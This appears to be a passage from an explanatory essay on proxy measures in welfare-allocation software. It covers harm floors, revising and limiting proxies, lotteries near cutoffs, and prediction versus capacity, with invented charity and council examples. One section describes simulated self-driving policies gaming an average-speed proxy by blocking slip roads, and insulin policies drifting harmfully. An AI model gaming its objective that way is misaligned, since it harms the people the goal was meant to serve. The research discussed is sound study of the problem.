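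The charity could not use this ordering unchanged, because each new client needs a place that somebody else gives up. Scauda and colleagues note that adding limits on resources, or separate limits for each group, generally means there is no longer a single ranking, although a computer can still solve the problem. Their cap applies to the whole population, so it does not guarantee protection to any person or group. They compare the ordering with the philosopher John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst-off, but the ordering protects people whom a change would make worse off. In the befriending example, these might be the charity's least lonely clients.

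### Floors for individuals and groups

A floor gives each person a guarantee that a population-wide cap does not. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies software that makes the same kinds of choice for many people who disagree. The paper measures each person's welfare relative to a default in which the software picks between two options at random.

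For example, a food charity's software chooses which of two shelters gets a delivery. Farah gains 3 points and Tom loses 2 if it favours the poorer shelter over the nearer one. If it favours the nearer one, Farah loses 3 and Tom gains 2. In other decisions, both gain 1 point if it favours the shelter that has waited longer. The software maximises their total by always favouring the poorer shelter and the one that has waited longer, which gives Farah 4 points and Tom −1. If neither person's score may fall below 0, the software can favour the poorer shelter only 75% of the time. Farah then gets 2.5 points and Tom gets 0, so the total falls from 3 to 2.5.

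Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the solution under this kind of floor also maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below their floors. Tom's weight rises from 1 to 1.5. At that weight, his 2-point loss exactly offsets Farah's 3-point gain, which is why the software can mix the two choices. The extra 0.5 is also the amount by which total welfare falls for each point the floor rises. The same mathematics applies to group floors if the group's average welfare replaces the individual's.

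Another of their constraints allows individual losses if the average social gain is large enough. With *public spirit* γ between 0 and 1, a person accepts a loss when (1 − γ) × own loss ≤ γ × average social gain. In the befriending example, each current client loses 1 point and the average gain across all 200 people is also 1 point, so the move is allowed if γ is at least 0.5. At γ = 0, no one accepts any loss, so the rule is as strict as an absolute constraint.

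The researchers tested their methods on people's real choices. In the kidney data, each respondent made about 400 choices between two patients, who differed in features such as years waiting, expected life gained and number of elderly dependants. In the food data, 19 people connected with the charity 412 Food Rescue each made 45 choices between possible recipients. In both datasets, people mostly agreed about which features should count in a recipient's favour but disagreed about how much. When a system answered each question as a randomly chosen respondent would, it lost 15.7% of the achievable welfare for kidneys and 31.0% for food.

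Those figures do not measure how much a no-harm rule lowers average welfare. The detailed results for harm floors come from 2,387 people who judged chatbot answers. Maximising total welfare left some of them worse off than random choices would have. The floors prevented losses beyond the chosen limit but lowered average welfare, mostly because of a small number of people whose floors were hard to meet.

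"Welfare" in these data means how closely the system follows a respondent's views. A floor would therefore protect respondents with unusual views about who should get a kidney, but not patients who don't get one. Those views are not perfectly stable, since respondents in the kidney data who saw the same pair of patients again changed their choice 6.9% of the time. To protect patients or hungry families, an organisation would have to base the floors on their outcomes, which are much harder to predict.

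### The paralysis argument

Constraints on harm face a deeper objection if all the consequences of an action count. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, point out that driving to the supermarket slightly delays other people. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a tiny delay can change which child they have. That child's whole life, including any accidents the child causes or prevents, is then partly a result of the drive. Over centuries, the drive may lead to a huge number of harms and a similar number of benefits, none of them foreseeable.

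Someone who cares only about total welfare can treat these effects as cancelling out. Someone who gives harm extra weight cannot. Suppose the drive is worth 1 point to the driver and indirectly causes 1,000 points of benefit and 1,000 points of harm, compared with staying at home. Its harm-penalised value is

1 + 1,000 − (1 + λ) × 1,000 = 1 − 1,000λ

This is negative for any λ above 0.001. The driver should therefore stay at home, and the same reasoning applies to nearly everything else anyone might do. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd and use it to argue against the usual constraints. For an allocation system whose default is the present policy, paralysis would mean never changing anything, because every option except the default is penalised.

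They consider several replies:

- Unforeseeable effects might not matter morally. But if this means ignoring every risk below some fixed probability, it would permit someone to press a button for a small benefit when there was a slightly lower chance of killing a million people.
- Harm that passes through other people's choices might not count. But an arms dealer who sells to a murderous dictator seems to share responsibility for the murders, even if a competitor would have made the same sale.
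- People who exist only because of the drive might not be able to complain about it. But the drive also affects many people who would have existed anyway, probably for hundreds of years.
- Staying still might also count as doing harm. A man who has fallen on somebody and refuses to move is killing her. MacAskill and Mogensen grant that such cases exist, but consider them unusual.

The most relevant reply for public policy is that the drive leaves nobody worse off *in expectation*. Each person is as likely to gain from its unforeseeable effects as to lose, so the driver could justify it to everyone in advance. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which a town considers an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of passengers. Everyone in the town might be safer on average with the ambulance,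 but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong for the town to use it.

"The Paralysis Argument" favours accepting a very demanding duty to do good, aimed at the far future. Someone who deliberately tries to improve the long run has foreseeable benefits to set against the unforeseeable harms, but few councils could adopt this duty as a housing policy.

The reply from expected welfare suggests a more modest rule for allocation systems, which is to penalise only what Sarvet and Stensrud call interventionist harm. This measure compares average outcomes for each recognisable person or group, so unforeseeable gains and losses cancel and the system can act. The charity's present clients are still protected, because everyone knows who would lose a visitor. The rule would also permit the ambulance case, so a council that shares Kamm's judgment needs a separate rule against software that deliberately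 kills.

### Why a proxy makes constraints more useful

If the charity knew that its points measured welfare perfectly, it would need a moral argument for refusing to move the places, because refusing would give up 200 points for the sake of the present clients' claims. When the points are only a proxy, there is also a practical argument for refusing, which even someone who cares only about total welfare can accept.

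The gain of 3 points is a prediction about people who have never had a visitor, and software that searches for large gains tends to pick overestimated ones. The loss to present clients is easier to check, because the charity can ask them what the visits do for them. Setting λ = 1 adds a margin for overestimated gains by requiring the predicted gain to be more than twice the loss. If the loss is accurate, a move that meets this requirement will raise welfare as long as the true gain is at least half the prediction. In the befriending example, the predicted gain is three times the loss, so the true gain only has to be more than a third of the prediction.

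A margin does not help when the objective and the constraint share the same error. If clients' loneliness scores fall because they have given up hoping for company, a rule that no score may rise will not detect the harm. A constraint based on different evidence is more useful, because the system can then do unnoticed damage only if both measures fail together. Such evidence could include how many people a client saw last week, whether she would have someone to call in an emergency, or whether she objects to the change.

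Constraints also limit how far the system can move from conditions people have experienced. This is valuable because nobody can list every good that the objective omits. A lunch club that has survived for 20 years may provide things no survey measures, and if it closes, its members may never meet again.

The same argument is much weaker when the starting point is unjust, as it was in the American hospitals. The charity in the example could reasonably maintain its existing friendships, give every vacant place to someone likely to gain more, and protect the lunch club with a separate rule. Whether it should also take visitors away from present clients depends on how sure it is about the three points.

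## Correcting or limiting a proxy in use

A no-harm rule limits the damage a proxy can do but leaves the proxy in place. Sometimes an organisation can switch to a better proxy, as the American hospitals could by ranking patients on illness instead of cost. When it has no better measure, it can still revise the proxy from time to time, restrict how far the software pursues it, or make less depend on it.

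### Changing the proxy as conditions change

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose treating every proxy as temporary. At regular intervals, people review the state of the world and give the system a new proxy, keep the old one or switch the system off. Each new proxy should cover the goods with the highest sensitivity, meaning those where a small increase adds the most value for the resources it uses.

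In Neth's example with two goods, where true value is x + y and the budget limits 2ˣ + 2ʸ to 20, software that maximises x can move a council from (2, 2) to (4, 2) without reducing y. There, a small increase in x uses four times as much of the budget as the same increase in y, so the council should make y the proxy. The software then reduces x to raise y, and true value peaks at 6.64, with both goods at about 3.32. If the next review comes too late, true value falls back to 6 when y reaches 4, and to 4.25 when y reaches its maximum.

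Reviews have to keep pace with the software. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee of steady improvement depends on a limit on how fast the system may change the world, and on the system wasting nothing. A wasteful system might destroy a great deal of something the proxy leaves out for a tiny gain in what it measures, and they prove that the best protection against the worst case is to switch the system off at once.

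Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack the measurements the scheme requires. To know when to switch to y, the council must know how much y there is and what a little more would be worth. The guarantee therefore fails, but a rough version of the scheme is still usable. Housing officers who can't measure isolation may still notice that new tenants now complain more about distance from relatives than about rent, and that is enough to choose next year's priority. This works only for goods that somebody thinks to ask about.

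### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests a less demanding method called "chill optimization". An organisation pursues the best proxy it can find and monitors whether life is getting better or worse overall. If things get worse, it stops and looks for a better proxy. The method may never reach the best outcome, and true value may fall from the start, but the losses should be limited.

Neth thinks the method is plausible for public policy but warns that harm may appear late. The earlier invented example of a comforting chatbot shows how serious a delay can be. Loneliness starts at 6, falls to 0.75 and first rises in week 8, when it reaches 1.0. By then the hidden harm is 2.0. If the service responds to the rise by introducing the user to people instead, loneliness climbs to 8.0 by week 12. That week it would have been 4.5 with continued comfort and 3.0 with introductions from the start.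 In this example, stopping at the first bad sign is too late, and for several weeks it looks like a mistake. The result depends on the assumption that the harm never fades.

A decline may also have a cause other than the programme. If a bus route closes and loneliness rises across the borough, the council may abandon a programme that was helping. It can guard against this by leaving a randomly chosen group out of the programme and comparing the two groups, since the closure affects both. The comparison is unreliable if the programme also harms the people left out, for example by closing a lunch club that both groups attend.

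Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a council surveys a fresh sample every month and stops the programme if a test with a 5% error rate shows harm. Even if the programme harms nobody, the council has a 46% chance of stopping it within a year. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) gives a range for total welfare at each moment, with a chosen probability that all the ranges are correct, so officials can check as often as they like. But the method needs a measurement of how much each recipient benefits, and it assumes that a person's average benefit stays the same over time, which would not be true of the comforting chatbot.

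### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers can act before damage occurs by keeping the software close to a policy that people already trust. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that a proxy usually looks sensible because it tracks the true goal under ordinary behaviour. On normal roads, for instance, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. But when simulated self-driving cars maximised average speed, they blocked the slip roads to keep motorway traffic flowing freely, and the drivers stuck behind them waited indefinitely.

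Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true goal under the trusted policy. Let P be the rise in the proxy under the new policy and G the change in true value, both in standard deviations. The main theorem is

G ≥ (P − √((1 − r²) × D)) ÷ r

D measures how much the new policy changes the mix of situations that arise. If a situation makes up a share p of cases under the old policy and q under the new one, D is the sum of q²/p over all situations, minus 1. The square root is the largest part of the proxy's rise that could be due to error, so any rise beyond it must reflect a real improvement.

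Suppose r is 0.8 and a new policy raises the share of one kind of case from 10% to 20%. D is then 0.11, and any rise in the proxy above 0.2 standard deviations guarantees some improvement. If the share instead rises from 1% to 11%, D is 1.01 and the proxy must rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations for the same guarantee. Both changes are ten percentage points, but the trusted policy provides much less evidence about rare cases. If the new policy produces a situation that the trusted policy never does, the theorem gives no guarantee.

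Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a method by subtracting a penalty based on D from the proxy. Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty, but it compares the actions two policies take, whereas D can compare the situations those actions lead to. The difference matters in a simulation of diabetes treatment where the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Each dose is only slightly smaller than the trusted policy's, but together the smaller doses push blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

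The table gives the true reward in four experiments. Higher numbers are better, and the units differ between rows.

| Experiment | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Usual penalty on actions | Penalty based on D | Trained on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
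| Chatbot replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

The penalty prevented disaster in every case, but the gains varied. It achieved about 86% of the improvement that training on the true goal would have brought in the insulin simulation, but only about 11% in the pandemic simulation. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers could identify because they could measure the true reward in their simulators. A council would have to estimate r by interviewing tenants in depth and then choose a penalty strength without knowing what result it would give.

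The quality of the method's results depends on how good the policy people trust is, so the method would have kept most of the bias in the American hospitals' old lists.

### Using more than one measure

Combining several measures can be more accurate than using one if their errors differ. Suppose each of three measures has a correlation of 0.6 with welfare. If their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of 0.79. If half of each measure's error variance is common to all three, the correlation is 0.68, and adding more measures of the same kind could not raise it above 0.73.

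Questionnaires tend to share errors, because a client whose expectations have fallen may answer all of them more cheerfully. A record of how often friends visit is a cruder measure, but lower expectations don't affect it.

The charity must also decide how to combine its measures. An average lets a large gain on one measure hide a loss on another. A rule that no measure may fall avoids this but would block almost every programme. If a programme has no effect on ten independent measures, and each is as likely to fall as rise, at least one will fall 99.9% of the time. The rule should therefore allow falls small enough to be due to chance.

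Neth objects to sets of proxies because every proxy in a set can miss the same good. If nobody measures whether neighbours know each other, adding five health measures won't protect those ties.

### Predicting long-term effects from early signs

Many of the effects that matter take years to appear. Economists sometimes estimate them with a *surrogate index*, which combines several early indicators into a forecast of the long-term outcome:

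1. Analysts take older records that contain both the early indicators and the long-term outcome, and calculate the average outcome for people with each combination of indicators.
2. They use those averages to predict the long-term outcome of everyone in a new trial.
3. They compare the average prediction for people who got the help with the average for people who did not.

Suppose older records show that people who see a friend weekly three months after joining a programme have an average wellbeing score of 7 after five years, compared with 5 for everyone else. In a new trial, 60% of people in the programme see a friend weekly after three months, compared with 40% of the control group. The programme's estimated effect on wellbeing after five years is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points.

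The key assumption is that the help affects the long-term outcome only through the early indicators. If the programme also makes participants less patient with their families, and this lowers each participant's wellbeing by 0.5 points by the fifth year, the true effect is a loss of 0.1 points. The index would miss this harm because it doesn't measure patience. The method also assumes that the link between friendship and later wellbeing is the same in the new trial as in the old records.

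A strong correlation between early and late outcomes, like the one between the employment of refugees in Switzerland after one year and after three, does not show that either assumption holds. Analysts can test an index on an old trial whose long-term results they know, but an index that works for one kind of help may not work for another.

The index is safer for judging a finished programme than for guiding one in progress. Once software is scored on weekly meetings with friends, it may arrange meetings that nobody enjoys, and the old records will no longer show what effects such meetings have.

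### Drawing lots near the cutoff

Applicants just above and just below a cutoff often have almost the same score, and the difference may be entirely due to error. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that fairness often requires a lottery in such cases. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people can have a *claim* to a good, meaning that fairness requires giving it to them. People with stronger claims should have a better chance of receiving the good, but those with slightly weaker claims should still have some chance.

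Suppose a council has two flats and five applicants, and scores each applicant's claim from 0 to 1. In a full lottery, it draws one name at a time, and each remaining applicant's chance is proportional to their score. In a partial lottery, it gives the first flat to the applicant with the strongest claim and draws lots for the second among the next three.

| Strength of claim | Chance under ranking | Chance in a partial lottery | Chance in a full lottery |
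|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 40% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 9% |

In 35% of cases, the full lottery leaves the strongest claimant without a flat. The philosopher Brad Hooker raised this kind of objection to Broome, using a case in which one patient will die without a medicine and another will only lose a finger. Giving the second patient any chance of the medicine seems very unfair to the first. Jain and colleagues accept the point and therefore propose partial lotteries.

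Jain and colleagues tested a partial lottery on records of 78,294 Swiss jobseekers who had received no assistance. About 44% of them were still unemployed a year later, compared with 63.3% of the quarter whom the models rated most at risk. Giving half the places to those with the highest scores and drawing lots for the rest among people on either side of the cutoff lowered the 63.3% figure by only 0.8 percentage points. The drop was small because the models barely distinguished between the people in the lottery.

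The case for a partial lottery is stronger when several organisations use similar software, because an applicant whom one model underrates may be rejected by all of them. In simulations with more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery lowered expected results by about 2% but also lowered the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by more than 20%.

A lottery spreads a proxy's errors without correcting them. In the American hospitals, a very sick patient with low medical bills might have scored too far below the cutoff to enter the lottery. But a lottery creates evidence about the effect of help and reduces the reward for adding a few false points to a score.

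### Helping more people instead of predicting better

An organisation can also rely less on individual scores by allocating resources to whole units, such as schools or neighbourhoods, based on average statistics. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) compares this simpler policy with software that picks individuals. In the paper's model, individual prediction does better only when inequality between units is low and the budget is high.

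An invented case shows why. A town has ten estates of 100 people each, and 500 of the 1,000 residents need help. Helping one person costs £100. Perfectly predicting who needs help costs £6,000 for the whole town, but the council already knows the share of residents who need help on each estate. In an unequal version of this town, that share is 95% on five estates and 5% on the other five.

| People in need who get help | Budget of £10,000 | Budget of £40,000 |
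|---|---|---|
| Equal estates, helping whole estates | 50 | 200 |
| Equal estates, predicting individuals | 40 | 340 |
| Unequal estates, helping whole estates | 95 | 380 |
| Unequal estates, predicting individuals | 40 | 340 |

Making the predictions uses up most of a small budget. If the estates are very unequal, an address is almost as informative as a prediction and costs nothing.

This reasoning fails for rare problems. If landlords file to evict 2% of a city's tenants, and 6% of those in the worst neighbourhood, outreach to that whole neighbourhood mostly reaches people who face no eviction. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) criticises Shirali and colleagues' conclusion on these grounds, calling untargeted outreach inefficient and potentially wasteful for events like eviction filings.

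*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares improving predictions with examining more people. An agency wants to find the worst-off share β of a population and can examine a share α. Its model explains a share R² of the variation in welfare. The value of the system is the proportion of the worst-off whom the agency examines. The paper assumes predictions and errors are normally distributed.

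If an agency is looking for the worst-off 20% of the population, can examine 20% of the population, and has a model with an R² of 0.25, the formula implies that it finds 44% of the worst-off. Raising R² to 0.45 would increase this to 54%, while keeping the original model and examining 40% of the population would increase it from 44% to 69%. The extra capacity therefore adds about 2.4 times as much as the better model, and is better value if it costs less than 2.4 times as much. The paper proves that a small increase in capacity also helps more than an equally small increase in R² whenever R² is between 0.15 and 0.85 and the agency can examine no more people than it is looking for. Better prediction matters most when R² is close to 0 or 1. Records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers gave similar results.

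*Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (2026) finds that extremely coarse estimates of the effect of help can still yield nearly optimal allocations. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali et al., 2025) shows in a model that while a planner waits to collect more data, the average ranking can get worse even as individual predictions improve.

The advice to expand capacity depends on how the planner measures welfare. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) used survey data from 4,694 Ethiopian households to simulate a cash transfer programme. Collecting data on a household cost $13, and each transfer was $100. When the goal was to reach as many people below the poverty line as possible, a typical programme, with data on 20% of households and transfers for 5%, already balanced data collection and transfers well.

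The researchers then used a welfare function that gives more weight to the very poor:

gain = ½ × (1/w² − 1/(w + b)²)

Here w is what the household consumes without the transfer and b is the transfer. Under this function, $100 is worth seven times as much to someone living on $500 a year as to someone living on $1,000, although both are below the poverty line of $3 a day. It now matters much more which poor people get the money, and the planner should spend much of an initial budget on data.

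The size of the transfer also matters. With data coverage fixed at 20%, the best plan gave larger sums to fewer households at low budgets and smaller sums to more households at higher budgets. This sharp switch disappeared when the planner could also vary how much data to collect, so planners should be wary of general rules about whether to buy data or capacity. Some services, such as liver transplantation, don't have this choice because money can't double the supply of donor organs.

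### Letting the people affected set the goal

If the right goal depends on how people weigh one good against another, an organisation can ask them. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) presents a method in which each participant builds a computer model of their own views, and the models then vote on the participants' behalf. Its case study was a service that transports donated food and has to balance fairness against efficiency. The paper reports that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and that the process improved procedural fairness.

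Whoever chooses the participants in a vote can decide its result. In a made-up vote, three models that represent drivers and two that represent food recipients rank a nearby church, a pantry at a medium distance and a distant shelter whose clients are the poorest. Each model gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its third. The drivers' models rank the church first and the shelter last, and the recipients' models do the reverse. The church wins with 6 points to the pantry's 5 and the shelter's 4. If there were two drivers' models and three recipients' models, the shelter would win.

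Involving the people affected by a system can reveal things that matter to them but that designers would never have listed, such as whether a food bank's clients can cook the food they receive. It is less useful for predicting what a policy will achieve, because participants may sincerely prefer a rule that turns out badly. People may also feel that a process is fair without being any better fed, so an organisation still has to measure results.

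People can also be involved without voting by model. Food Rescue Hero's *People Over Algorithms* describes software that suggests recipients for donations, partly by how long it has been since each last received one. The software is meant to leave important decisions to local staff who know the community. Staff can correct a poor suggestion, but food recipients have no vote on which factors the software uses.

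### Declining to automate

Some critics think organisations should usually not build systems that base decisions about individuals on machine-learning predictions of their future, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that the same flaws recur across uses of these systems, are hard to fix with better technology and cancel out the promised benefits. It concludes that any such system should count as illegitimate by default until its developer explains how it avoids these flaws.

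Several of Wang and colleagues' criticisms describe problems that allocation systems have shown in practice: the predicted outcome may differ from the one people care about, accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions, people may change their behaviour to get a better score, and applicants may have no way to contest a result. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and other documents to test their thesis, and concluded that predictive optimisation fails by its own standards. *AI cannot predict the future* explains that they also turned their seven criticisms into a rubric of 27 questions, which campaigners can use to challenge a system and developers can use to check one.

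Under this argument, the organisation with the money and the data bears the burden of proof, which is reasonable when applicants can't see the model. The argument doesn't apply to automated systems that make no predictions about people, such as a lottery or a waiting list that awards points for overcrowding.

The main reply is that officials rely on proxies too. A housing officer who trusts a neat application or a confident manner is predicting who will be a good tenant, and nobody can inspect how the officer weighs these signs. Jain and colleagues note that judges often disagree with one another about the same case and with their own earlier decisions in similar cases. They add that social biases concentrate the resulting bad outcomes on marginalised groups. In the hospitals that ranked patients by cost, doctors could correct the list but corrected little of it. In Northampton County's randomised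 trial, reports of maltreatment fell when supervisors saw a risk score.

This reply shows that a council should compare software with the decisions its officers actually make, not with ideal ones. But it does not show that errors by officers and errors by software are equally serious. A prejudiced officer affects only the cases that officer handles, while a mistake in a national system affects everyone who applies. An officer can also listen to an applicant's explanation. A South African applicant whose only deposit was a loan could have explained this to a clerk in a minute, but the automated check had no way to take the explanation into account.
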